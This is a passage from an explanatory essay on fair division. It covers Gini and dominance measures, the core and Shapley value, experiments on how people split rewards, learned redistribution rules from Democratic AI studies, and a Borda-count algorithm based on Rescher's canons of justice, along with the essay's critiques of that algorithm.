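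The ranking also reverses under Kostreva and Ogryczak's theory, which compares running totals instead of the Gini index. For receipts, the totals are 9, 18 and 27 under equal shares and 3, 12 and 27 under proportional shares, so equal shares equitably dominate. For net gains, they are −1, 2 and 9 under equal shares and 1, 4 and 9 under proportional shares, so proportional shares dominate. Two people who accept all of the theory's axioms can therefore rank the two rules in opposite orders, because the axioms don't specify whether to measure receipts or net gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the index problem. Receipts seem the right thing to compare if the £18 came from a grant that the three only handled. But if Ada saved her £10 from her wages, she has good reason to insist on net gains.

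The Gini index is also unreliable when some values are negative. Under equal shares, the gaps between the three net gains are the same as the gaps between the contributions (£4, £4 and £8), whatever the project earns. The index divides these gaps by the total gain. If the project had grown by 10%, the index would be 2.96, although it cannot normally exceed 1. It would be undefined with no growth and negative with a loss. The running totals still work in all these cases.

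### Needs, rations and lotteries

Suppose also that Ada, Ben and Cleo have bills of £8, £12 and £16 to pay. The £27 covers three quarters of the £36 they need, so shares in proportion to need are £6, £9 and £12. *Fairness and Fair Division* (2022) describes the philosopher John Broome's influential view that fairness means satisfying claims proportionally. That view supports this division if people's claims are based on their needs, and a division of £15, £9 and £3 if their claims are based on their contributions.

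Under rationing, as on the solar street, nobody gets more than they need, so Ada takes £8 and the other two split the remaining £19. The group could also draw lots, then take what they need in that order until the money runs out. If Ben goes first and Cleo second, Ben takes £12, Cleo takes £15, and Ada gets nothing.

| Rule | Receipts of Ada, Ben, Cleo | Net gains | Gini of receipts | Gini of net gains |
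|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 9, 9, 9 | −1, 3, 7 | 0 | 0.59 |
| By contribution | 15, 9, 3 | 5, 3, 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| By need | 6, 9, 12 | −4, 3, 10 | 0.15 | 1.04 |
| Ration | 8, 9.50, 9.50 | −2, 3.50, 7.50 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Lottery (average of all orders) | 5.33, 8.83, 12.83 | −4.67, 2.83, 10.83 | 0.19 | 1.15 |

Ben gains about £3 under every rule, because he put in a third of the money and has a third of the needs. The choice of rule mostly moves money between Ada and Cleo.

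On average, the lottery gives each person about as much as shares by need would, but the result of any single draw is very different. Every draw pays at least one person's bill in full, and four of the six possible orders pay two. Shares by need leave all three people short. The lottery is therefore attractive when meeting only part of a need does little good, for example if the electricity company cuts off anyone who underpays.

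Shares by need also reward exaggeration. If Cleo claimed to need £36, her share would rise from £12 to £17.36, but under rationing she would still get £9.50. A group that cannot check people's needs may therefore reasonably prefer rationing, even though it gives less to the person who needs the most.

### Cooperative games and the core

Ada gains only when the group divides by contribution. Under each of the other rules, she would have done better on average to keep her £10. Whether that makes those rules unfair depends partly on what she could have done without the others, which is the subject of cooperative game theory.

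A cooperative game consists of a set N of players and a characteristic function v. A coalition S is any group of players, and v(S) is the amount that S could earn on its own. An empty coalition earns nothing. The problem is to divide v(N), the amount that all the players earn together.

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. The shares must add up to v(N), and the members of each coalition S must together receive at least v(S). De Clippel and Rozen (2013), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, point out that the core also has moral appeal, since any other division takes from some people what they could have earned themselves.

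Suppose any coalition could have increased its money by half. Ada alone would have had £15, Ben £9 and Cleo £3, and each pair would have had the sum of its members' amounts. The only division in the core is then £15 for Ada, £9 for Ben and £3 for Cleo.

If the project instead needed all three of them, a smaller group could only keep the money it started with. The core would then contain every division in which nobody makes a loss. Equal shares would still be outside it, because Ada would put in £10 and get back £9.

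Some games have no core. If any two of the three could earn the whole £27 without the third, every division would give some pair less than £27, and that pair would have a reason to leave.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that always picks exactly one division. Imagine that the agents join the project one at a time, and that each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. An agent's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible orders of joining:

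Shᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not include agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) sets out formally:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
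- Symmetry: two agents get the same share if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the group plays two games, each agent's share of the combined game is the sum of its shares in the separate games. (Some versions strengthen this to linearity, which also covers games scaled up or down.)

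If every coalition can grow its money by half, Ada adds £15 to any coalition she joins, Ben adds £9 and Cleo adds £3. The Shapley value therefore gives the same shares as dividing in proportion to contributions.

Now suppose the project earns a bonus of £6 if both Ada and Cleo take part, perhaps because one can design the product and the other can sell it. The total is then £33. Whichever of the two joins later brings in the bonus, and each joins later in half of all orders. Ada adds £15 or £21, an average of £18, and Cleo adds £3 or £9, an average of £6. Ben still gets £9.

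Dividing the £33 in proportion to contribution would give Ada £18.33, Ben £11 and Cleo £3.67. Ben would get £2 of the bonus without helping to create it, while Cleo, who was essential to it, would get 67p. This division is not in the core, because Ada and Cleo would receive £22 together but could earn £24 without Ben. In the core, Ben gets £9, and Ada and Cleo can split the bonus in any way. The Shapley value splits the bonus equally between them.

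The example also shows why only one rule can satisfy the axioms. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains that any game breaks down into simple parts, each of which counts only when all the members of one coalition are present. Here the parts are £15 that requires only Ada, £9 that requires only Ben, £3 that requires only Cleo, and £6 that requires both Ada and Cleo. Within each part, anyone outside the coalition is a null player and gets nothing, while symmetry and efficiency require the members to split the amount equally. Additivity then requires each agent's total to be the sum of their shares.

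The Shapley value depends heavily on what the smaller groups could have earned. If there were no bonus and the project needed all three people to earn its £9 profit, the Shapley shares would be £13, £9 and £5, which gives everyone their own money back plus £3. So the rule supports shares by contribution in one version of the story and equal net gains in the other, although the two versions differ only in the earnings of groups that never formed. A real group would have to estimate those earnings, and Ada and Cleo would have opposite interests in the estimate.

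The Shapley value is always in the core when a game is convex, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. In other games it can fall outside the core. In one of de Clippel and Rozen's games, a person could earn $40 by working with either of two others, and all three together could earn no more. The core gives that person the whole $40 because each partner is replaceable. The Shapley value gives that person $26.67 and each partner $6.67. The core seems to describe bargaining power here more than fairness, because it leaves nothing for the partner who does the work.

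### The cost of exact computation

A game with n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 coalition values, as *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes. That is seven values for three agents and more than a billion for thirty. Computing the exact Shapley value requires all of them unless the game has a simple structure, such as a few bonuses that each require certain members.

*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the Shapley value as an agent's expected contribution when everyone joins in a random order. The usual shortcut is to draw some orders at random and average the agent's contribution over those. With ten orders, Cleo might join after Ada in seven of them. Cleo would then get £4.20 of the bonus and Ada £1.80, although they are equally responsible for it.

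Sampling keeps most of the Shapley value's appealing properties. The earnings in each sampled order add up to exactly £33, so the averages do too, and a null player still gets nothing. But sampling can break equal treatment, because two members who contribute the same may get different shares. The typical error in Cleo's share is about 95p with ten orders, 30p with a hundred and 3p with ten thousand, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many orders. The group also has to trust whoever draws the orders, since a dishonest member could keep drawing until the result suited them.

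### How people divide other people's earnings

De Clippel and Rozen tested whether people share these ideas of fairness. They asked 89 people in a laboratory at Brown University to divide money among three others. The recipients had answered trivia questions to win objects that were worth money only in combination, such as a left shoe and a right shoe. Those dividing the money knew what each combination was worth but not who had won what, and their own pay did not depend on the division.

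When every pair of recipients could earn the same amount, nearly everyone chose an equal split. In another game, two of the recipients could earn $60 together, and the third added nothing. The Shapley value is $30, $30 and $0, but the average division was about $24, $24 and $11. People gave more to the recipients who added more, but they still gave some money to the one who added nothing. Across all the games, the average divisions were close to a weighted average of the Shapley value (about 38%) and equal shares (62%).

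A later version of the study, de Clippel and Rozen (2020), added two treatments. Assigning the objects at random instead of through a quiz made little difference to the weights, which is surprising if people want to reward effort. The other treatment used stories about the recipients. In one, they were musicians who could earn $900 as a trio, or $800, $600 or $400 as a duo, depending on which two performed. None could perform solo. With stories like this, the weight on the Shapley value was about 50% larger.

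None of these recipients could earn anything alone. D'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, gave online workers similar problems about three video game players who had won 60 pieces of gold together, but varied how much each player could have won alone. Equal splits were again the most common, and at least 25 of 75 people chose one in each game of the first experiment. People who divided the gold unequally mostly looked at the solo winnings and paid less attention to what players added to one another's teams.

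The second experiment, with 74 people, included games in which the solo winnings were misleading. In one, players A and B could each win 15 alone and C nothing, but C was so useful as a partner to A that the Shapley value gave A 30 and B and C 15 each. In games of this type, most divisions fell between equal shares and a split of 30 for A, 30 for B and nothing for C. People therefore gave C less and B more than the Shapley value. Their choices also violated additivity, which de Clippel and Rozen's participants had respected on average.

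The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because de Clippel and Rozen's participants had no solo earnings to go by. If d'Eon and Larson's result held here, Cleo would lose out, because someone who looked only at the solo earnings of £15, £9 and £3 would miss her part in the bonus, which accounts for half of her Shapley share.

### What a division does to the next round

So far, the contributions have been fixed, but Ada will probably remember the £1 she lost. Suppose the three repeat the project with equal shares, and anyone who makes a loss stops contributing but still collects a share.

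| Round | Contributions of Ada, Ben, Cleo | Share each | Net gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 6, 2 | 9 | −1, 3, 7 |
| 2 | 0, 6, 2 | 4 | 4, −2, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Under equal shares, Cleo has gained £8 in total by the time the project collapses. Under proportional shares, she gains only £1 a round, but nobody makes a loss and the project can continue. From the ninth round on, even Cleo is better off than under equal shares.

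This kind of effect is central to Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities that benefit the worst off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the principle requires strict equality if pay has no effect on how hard people work. The more people respond to incentives, the more inequality it can allow.

Real contributions do respond to the rule. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had groups of four play an investment game over ten rounds. One player, the "head", received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Everyone decided how many coins to invest in a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule returned it to the players. The researchers compared three rules named after political philosophies:

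- *Strict egalitarian* divides the fund equally.
- *Libertarian* returns 1.6 coins for every coin invested, so each player in effect invests alone.
- *Liberal egalitarian* divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that players invested.

If Ada had started with £20 and invested half, while Ben and Cleo had invested everything they had, the liberal egalitarian rule would give Ada £5.40 and Ben and Cleo £10.80 each. The rule treats people as responsible for what share of their money they invest, but not for how much they started with.

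Investments fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players quickly learned to invest more, but the head player did not, and invested less when the others were poorer. This reduced the fund for everybody. Even a rule that fits a moral theory well can lead the person with the most to give to contribute less.

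An unfair division may also make people less cooperative in other dealings with the same group. In *Fair Cooperation*, Guan and Sofianos (2024) registered a plan to test this with 640 people. Groups would first share out 5% or 50% of what their members had earned from puzzles, then play a public goods game. They predicted that more redistribution would raise contributions, but less so if people considered it unfair.

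### Letting players vote on the rule

Koster and colleagues then looked for a rule that players would prefer to all three. They first trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to imitate how people had invested and voted in earlier games. A second program learned by trial and error which redistribution rules won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play again for money. The chance of replaying a rule equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

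| Rival rule | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who invested less than about half their coins. It therefore allowed for unequal starting points while punishing free-riding. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small and disappeared in the games with the most unequal endowments, where it got 47.4% of the votes, which was not reliably different from half.

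The poorer players evidently did better when the rich player had a reason to keep investing. When the researchers trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped investing, the whole group earned less, and 57.2% of real players preferred the original learned rule. This suggests that the original rule did not win simply by taking money from one rich player and giving it to three poorer voters.

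Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players to act as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 62.4% of new players preferred the learned rule. The referees gave too little to poorer players who invested most of what they had.

These votes are good evidence of what players of this game like but weaker evidence of what is fair, because a majority can vote for a rule that mistreats a minority, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. They also stress that they were proposing a research method, not government by AI. The players had to work out each rule from experience, so explaining the rules in words might have changed their votes.

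### From winning votes to keeping a pool alive

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the successors, including HCMD-zero, which does not use rival rules designed by researchers. It starts from a random rule, collects people's votes between two versions of it, trains an improved rule on simulated copies of those people, and repeats. After about seven cycles, its rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

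Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, the published version of the common-pool experiments whose surplus and inequality figures appeared earlier. The program was now designed to maximise the players' total earnings instead of their votes. It also had a memory, and the pool carried over from one round to the next. Four players started with a pool of 200 units. In each round, the program allocated units to the players, who chose how much to return, and the returned units grew by 40%. To keep the pool from shrinking, the players had to return about 71% of what they received.

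Both simple rules did badly. With equal allocations, people kept too much and the pool usually ran out. Only 5% of games reached the last of the 40 rounds with all four players still active. With allocations in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% of games reached the last round, but never with all four players. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return from then on. Rewarding contributions can therefore prevent later ones if people need their share in order to contribute.

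The trained program produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with almost 0.4. It cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. It also divided more equally when the pool was fuller. In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their surplus rose from game to game under a retrained version of the program and fell under the proportional rule.

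The researchers then wrote a formula based on what they had learned. With R units in the pool, it divides a fraction w = (R/200)²² equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. At 200 units everyone gets an equal share, but at 190 the equally divided part is about a third of the pool, and at 180 about a tenth. The formula produced as much surplus as the original program and slightly less than the retrained one, with lower inequality than either.

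Players also said the formula was fairer and easier to understand, and that they would rather play with it again. The comparison somewhat favours the formula, because the researchers had explained how it worked but had told players only the program's goal. Still, a rule that people can understand has an advantage when they decide whether to trust it with their contributions in the next round.

Simulations on networks give similar results. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) placed agents in many small, overlapping pools, where an agent that ran too low on resources could not contribute. Equal allocation drove cooperation to almost zero. Proportional allocation kept about half of the agents cooperating, but with a Gini index of about 0.65. On networks where a few agents have very many connections,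 a trained planner raised cooperation to almost 100%, with a Gini index of about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues also extracted a simpler rule from the planner. It protects agents with few connections from running out, rewards contributions by those in the middle, and redistributes away from the best-connected agents. The simulated agents change their behaviour according to a fixed formula, so they cannot resent a rule or look for ways around it as people can. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that learned rules are not guaranteed to withstand players who set out to exploit them. Players who know that a program is learning from their behaviour could even change how they play to get a rule that suits them.

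## How can competing claims be combined into one allocation?

Ada could claim a larger share of the £27 because she had put in £10, and Cleo could because she had the largest bill. None of the five rules for dividing their money took account of both claims. Nicholas Rescher thought that a just division usually has to take account of more than one claim. In *Self-organising common-pool resource allocation and canons of distributive justice* (2012), Pitt, Schaumeier, Busquets and Macbeth turned his theory into an algorithm for sharing a common pool. A journal version followed in 2014.

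### Rescher's seven canons

Rescher observed in 1966 that earlier thinkers had defined justice as treating people wholly or mainly in one of seven ways:

- as equals;
- according to their needs;
- according to their actual productive contribution;
- according to their efforts and sacrifices;
- according to the value of their socially useful services;
- according to supply and demand;
- according to their ability, merit or achievements.

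He called these the canons of distributive justice and argued that each is inadequate on its own. On the solar street, dividing by need alone would give House A no credit for supplying half the power. Dividing by contribution alone would leave House C short whenever its panels did badly, and equal shares would ignore both House A's contribution and House C's need. Dividing by effort alone would reward a family for spending every weekend repairing an old panel that produces almost nothing.

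Rescher concluded that justice means treating people according to their legitimate claims, both positive and negative. A negative claim is a reason to give someone less, for example because they took too much last week. A group therefore has to decide which claims are legitimate in its situation, how to accommodate several at once, and what to do when they conflict.

Rescher still held this view late in his career. According to *Moderation in the Pursuit of Justice Is a Virtue* (Gordon, 2024), he thought inequality unfair only where people's valid claims are equal, so a ship's captain can fairly earn more than the cabin boy. He also rejected envy-freeness as a test because it depends on people's feelings. Someone might dislike himself so much that he is happy for a rival to get nearly everything, but the division would still be unfair.

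Rescher held that fair shares are proportional to claims. This rule is easy to apply when all the claims are of one kind, but it doesn't specify how to add the 0.6 units that House A supplied to the 0.5 units that House C needs. Pitt, Schaumeier, Busquets and Macbeth avoided the problem by using rankings instead of amounts.

### Turning the canons into a queue

Their algorithm runs in LPG′, the game of scarcity and cheating described earlier, and relies on records of what agents did. Pitt and Mertzani list eight measures:

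| Canon | Measure | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Average allocation | Lowest |
| Equality | How often the agent received anything | Lowest |
| Equality | Satisfaction | Lowest |
| Need | Average demand | Lowest |
| Contribution | Average amount provided | Highest |
| Effort | Rounds spent in the group | Highest |
| Social utility | Rounds spent as head | Highest |
| Supply and demand | Rounds in which the agent took exactly its allocation | Highest |

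The algorithm leaves out merit, which has no obvious meaning in this game.

The measure of need seems backwards, because it favours whoever has asked for the least. Ospina and Sánchez explain that similar agents should demand about the same amount over time, so the one that has demanded the least so far must need the most. But if needs vary at random from night to night, low demand last month doesn't predict high need tonight. If someone in House A depends on medical equipment, House A will ask for more every night and always rank last on need. The measure does discourage exaggeration, which may be the best reason to use it.

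The algorithm treats each measure as a voter in a Borda count, a voting method that awards points by rank. With n agents, the top agent on a measure gets n points, the next gets n − 1, and the last gets 1. Each measure k also has a weight wₖ between 0 and 1, so agent i's score is

B(i) = w₁ × points₁(i) + w₂ × points₂(i) + …

The head then takes the agents in order of score and meets each request in full until the pool runs out.

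Pitt and Mertzani give an example with three agents and three unnamed canons, each weighted 1/3. On the solar street, the canons could be compliance (the measure for supply and demand), equality and need. Suppose House A has the best record of taking only its allocation, House B has received the least so far, and House C has asked for the least.

| Canon and its ranking | House A | House B | House C |
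|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance: A, C, B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Equality: B, C, A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Need: C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score (total ÷ 3) | 1.67 | 2 | 2.33 |

House C goes first because it doesn't rank last on any canon, although it ranks first on only one. If the pool holds 1.2 units, C gets the 0.5 it asked for, and then B gets the 0.6 it asked for. A asked for 0.7 but gets only the remaining 0.1.

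House A might object that it supplied half of that pool. If the street added contribution as a fourth canon, A would get three more points, B two and C one. All three houses would then have 8 points, and the queue would depend on how the street broke ties. So the result can depend heavily on which claims the group recognises.

### Voting on the weights

At the end of each round, the agents vote on the canons, again by Borda count. Each agent ranks the canons by how many points they gave it, and tied canons split the points for the places they share. In the example, House A got 3 points from compliance and 1 from each of the other two canons, so it gives 3 points to compliance and 1.5 to each of the others.

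| Voter | Compliance | Equality | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| House B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| House C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

The mean total is 6. Canons above the mean gain weight and canons below it lose weight, so the canon of need gains weight, the canon of compliance loses weight and the canon of equality stays the same. Pitt and Mertzani connect this step with Ostrom's principle of participation in rule-making.

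Compliance loses here because only House A ranks first on it, even though all three houses might agree that following the rules matters. In a group where most agents often cheat, the honest ones could lose this vote repeatedly.

The agents can change the weights but not the measures, so they couldn't, for example, decide to measure need differently. Pitt and Mertzani accept that the method is fair only if everyone agrees on the legitimate claims and on how the weights adapt.

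### What happened in the simulations

Pitt and colleagues summarise experiments in which researchers generated random populations of agents that followed the rules and agents that cheated, and tried different subsets of the eight measures. The researchers compared weights that the agents voted on with fixed weights, rationing and random allocation. They measured fairness by dividing each agent's total allocation by its total demand and computing the Gini index of these ratios.

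Only the full set of measures, with weights set by vote, produced a group that lasted and benefited its compliant members. This method was also fairer than rationing or fixed weights. When several groups used different methods, compliant agents preferred to join the one with voted weights. Subsets of the measures did worse, which gives some support to Rescher's view that justice requires several canons.

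These results are weaker support for the claim that the method is uniquely fair. Pitt and Mertzani report that it was fairer than rationing and fixed weights, but they don't include random allocation in that comparison. Random allocation is hard to beat on accumulated totals, because good and bad luck tend to even out over many rounds.

### How unequal rounds add up to equal totals

The allocations in these simulations were unequal in single rounds but nearly equal in total, largely because, under the equality measures, an agent that misses out in one round moves up the queue for the next.

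Suppose three houses on a street each ask for 0.6 units every night from a pool of 1.2, which is enough for two of them. The street orders its queue only by average allocation and breaks ties alphabetically.

| Night | Houses served | Totals so far (A, B, C) | Gini, this night | Gini, totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | C, A | 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
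| 3 | B, C | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 4 | A, B | 1.8, 1.8, 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

No house is ever more than one request ahead of another, and that gap matters less as the totals grow. After 100 nights, the index of the totals is about 0.003, although the index for each night taken alone is 0.33.

The other canons can keep the totals unequal. If houses were ranked only by contribution, and A always supplied the most and C the least, C would get nothing on any night and the index of the totals would stay at 0.33. The totals therefore become nearly equal only if equality has enough weight or the agents take turns doing well on the other canons.

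The queue also affects how long agents stay, since they leave after too many rounds of low satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after a good night or towards 0 after a bad one, and a house leaves after three nights in a row below 0.1. Ospina and Sánchez use these values, which they base on the 2014 paper. Under rationing, each house would get 0.4 units a night, always less than it asked for, so all three would leave after 18 nights. With the queue, each house gets its full request two nights out of three, and its satisfaction settles between about 0.63 and 0.70.

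This gives the queue a built-in advantage. A house that gets 0.59 of the 0.6 units it asked for becomes as dissatisfied as one that gets nothing. That makes sense for a computing job that needs a minimum amount of memory to run, but less sense for heating, where getting most of a request is far better than getting nothing. Rationing might have kept its members for longer if partial allocations had counted towards satisfaction.

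### A version for ad hoc networks

Ospina and Sánchez (2025), whose review of fairness measures is discussed above, adapted the algorithm for ad hoc networks, in which devices such as phones or vehicles connect directly without a controller. They simulated 30 agents and repeated each experiment 50 times. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the pool recovers when agents take no more than their allocations and shrinks when they take more.

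In a test with only compliant agents, equal weights and 2,500 rounds, average satisfaction was 0.98 with the canons, 0.50 with random allocation and 0.48 with equal shares. The Gini index was below 0.003 for all three methods and highest for the canons. This is further reason to doubt that accumulated totals can show that the canons are fairer than chance.

Satisfaction differed so much because the pool held enough, on average, for everybody's needs, but only the method based on canons took account of what agents had asked for. Equal shares gave some agents more than they needed and others less. A rationing rule that passed the unused part of each share to other agents, like the one in the earlier solar round, would have been a stronger baseline.

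Ospina and Sánchez dropped one of the algorithm's equality measures, the number of rounds in which an agent received anything, because it helped rule-breaking agents get resources. They also tried setting the weights with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many random combinations of weights and scores each by the agents' average satisfaction after a number of rounds. It then keeps the better half, combines pairs of them with small random changes, and repeats.

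They tested both versions with 27 compliant agents and three that cheated with probability 0.25. The cheats either asked for more than they needed or took more than their allocation. The table gives the fraction of the pool left at the end.

| Equality measures | Weights | Cheats exaggerate demands | Cheats take too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | Fixed | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Original three | Voted | 0.63 | 0.02 |
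| One dropped | Fixed | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| One dropped | Voted | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| One dropped | Genetic search | 0.85 | 0.03 |

With the original measures, voting doubled what was left when agents exaggerated. Once the researchers dropped the troublesome measure, fixed weights did better than voting and about as well as the genetic search. Much of voting's apparent value may therefore have come from correcting for a badly chosen measure. The games differed, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that designers should examine the measures before adding a vote. Ospina and Sánchez warn that dropping the measure makes the method less egalitarian, which may matter more in a participatory community than in a centrally run network.

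Every version failed when agents took too much. The canons only determine what an agent may take, so they can't stop an agent at the back of the queue from taking more. In this game, that shrinks the pool for everyone in later rounds. Ospina and Sánchez conclude that the method also needs penalties.

When agents were less patient, so that their satisfaction fell faster after a disappointment, they turned to cheating before the allocations could even out, and neither way of adapting the weights made much difference. With three agents exaggerating their demands, the method gradually became less effective as the group grew from 20 to 100 agents, but group size had no effect when everyone complied.

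### Errors in the printed formulas

The rule that Ospina and Sánchez print for updating the weights cannot work as written. It multiplies each old weight by (the canon's score − the mean score)/(the total score). For the example with scores of 5.5, 6 and 6.5 and weights of 1/3, the new weights would be −0.009, 0 and 0.009. Any canon scoring below the mean would get a negative weight, so ranking high on it would count against an agent. The paper then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which is impossible here because they add up to 0. The new weights add up to 0 whenever the old ones are equal.

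The formula was probably meant to be

new weight = old weight × (1 + (score − mean)/total).

This would give weights of 0.324, 0.333 and 0.343, which add up to 1 and move in the right directions.

Even the corrected formula favors canons that already have large weights, because Ospina and Sánchez multiply a canon's votes by its current weight before comparing the product with the mean. Suppose three canons have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agents like them equally. The largest weight would rise to about 0.56 in one round and keep growing until that canon dominated. Pitt and Mertzani's example avoids this problem by comparing the unweighted votes.

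In a similar error, the printed allocation procedure reverses a comparison, so an agent would receive its full request only when the pool was too small to cover it. These errors may be in the text and not the simulations, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to correct them.

### Exaggeration, tactical votes and extra members

The head meets requests in full, so whoever is at the front of the queue has a reason to ask for more. If House C asks for 0.9 units instead of 0.5, it gets all 0.9, and House B gets only 0.3. Rationing would not reward C for this.

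Exaggerating later moves C down the queue on two measures, because it raises both C's average demand and its average allocation. But it can also help a house near the back. If the pool cannot cover that house's inflated request, its satisfaction falls, which moves it up on the satisfaction measure. The weights determine which effect is stronger. In Ospina and Sánchez's simulations, cheats exaggerated by random amounts at random times, so the results do not cover agents that learn when exaggeration helps them.

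Houses can also vote tactically on the weights. Compliance and equality each gave House C 2 points, so an honest vote ranks them equally. But equality is House B's best canon, and if C ranks it last instead, the totals become 6 for compliance, 5.5 for equality and 6.5 for need. Equality then loses weight, and C's lead over B grows. To do this, C only needs to know which canon helps its closest rival, which it can work out from the published scores.

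A Borda count can reverse the order of two agents when others join. Suppose two of three equally weighted canons place House A ahead of House B, and the third places B ahead of A. With only these houses, A leads by 5 points to 4. Two new houses then join, ranking below both A and B on the first two canons but between B and A on the third. A's total becomes 9 and B's becomes 10, so B moves ahead, although neither house has changed. In an open network where agents come and go, a device could exploit this by registering extra identities that rank in the right places.

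The compliance measure also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because it counts the rounds in which an agent took exactly its allocation instead of calculating the fraction. A house that joined 100 nights ago and cheated half the time would have 50 good nights, while a newcomer that never cheated would have only 10 after its tenth night. Dividing the count by the number of rounds since the agent joined would solve this.

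### What the group has to monitor and pay for

Ospina and Sánchez define the compliance canon more strictly, requiring an agent to provide everything it has, demand only what it needs and take only its allocation. They point out that in practice a group can enforce only the last requirement, because it cannot see what an agent has or needs. House A could therefore secretly keep back half its power without losing any credit for compliance, though it would lose some for contribution.

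The group also has to monitor the head. In the formal rules described by Pitt and colleagues, the head is permitted to allocate only to the agent at the front of the queue, but it has the power to allocate to any member, so an improper allocation would still take effect. Serving as head also improves an agent's own rank, because social utility is measured by time in the role. An agent could therefore seek the role to gain priority.

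Collecting votes also uses resources. With 30 agents, 100 rounds require 3,000 ballots. Pitt and colleagues note that communication is the main drain on batteries in sensor networks. In such a network, voting would draw on the resource the agents are trying to share. Ospina and Sánchez considered the extra overhead of adapting the weights hard to justify, given how well fixed weights did in their version.

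### Is the Borda count the right way to combine claims?

The Borda count is attractive mainly because it can combine kilowatt-hours with years of membership without converting one into the other. But it ignores the size of the differences between houses. If House A provided 0.60 units on average and House B provided 0.59, A gets one more point on contribution, just as it would if B had provided 0.10. The queue also departs from Rescher's idea that shares should be proportional to claims. When two houses have almost equal scores, one can get its full request on a given night while the other gets nothing, and the method relies on later nights to correct this.

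Other ways of voting would favour different ideas of justice. In *On the Justice of Voting Systems*, Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer compared a family of voting rules for choosing among three options. A rule approaching the Borda count was best for total welfare, while a rule approaching negative voting, in which people vote against an option, was best for the welfare of the worst-off voter. Plurality voting, in which everyone names a single favourite, did very poorly by both standards. If the result carries over to votes on the canons, a street whose residents care most about the worst-off household might do better to have each household vote against the canon it finds least acceptable.

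Plurality voting looks better when the aim is to keep people interested in justice after they have been outvoted. In simulations where disappointed people gradually cared more about their own gains, plurality voting and forming a social contract were both robust, while bargaining did badly. The case for the Borda count therefore depends on whether a group would rather maximize welfare from each decision or preserve goodwill over many decisions.

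### When agents learn whether to comply

In most of these simulations, the designers decided how often each agent would cheat. Agents in a real open network would probably learn from experience. Lewis and Ekárt studied agents that do in *Social and Asocial Learning in Collective Action Problems*. Their results test the assumption that a well-designed institution will keep its members, but not the queue itself, because they used a rationing rule instead of the canons.

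The agents drew from a pool that refilled from outside, like a reservoir, and took turns in a fixed order. Without an institution, the first agent eventually learned to take everything, and the Gini index approached 1. The institution gave each member a ration and checked 10% of the agents in every round. It confiscated what offenders had taken and barred them from making demands, for longer after each offence and eventually for good. In some versions, it also granted pardons, so a penalty level expired after 10 rounds without another detected offence.

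When every agent followed the rules with a fixed probability of 90%, the institution without pardons expelled its members and collapsed. An agent that breaks the rules in one round out of ten, and is checked in one round out of ten, gets caught about once in a hundred rounds. If penalties never expire, even this mostly honest agent will eventually be permanently banned. With pardons, its penalty level rises further only if it is caught again within 10 rounds, which has a probability of about 10%. Membership stayed high in the version with pardons, and the shares remained nearly equal.

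Lewis and Ekárt then let the agents learn in three ways:

- **Copying the majority.** The institution survived even when agents began with only a 10% chance of complying. While the pool was full, many agents happened to take no more than their ration, and others copied this accidental good behaviour.
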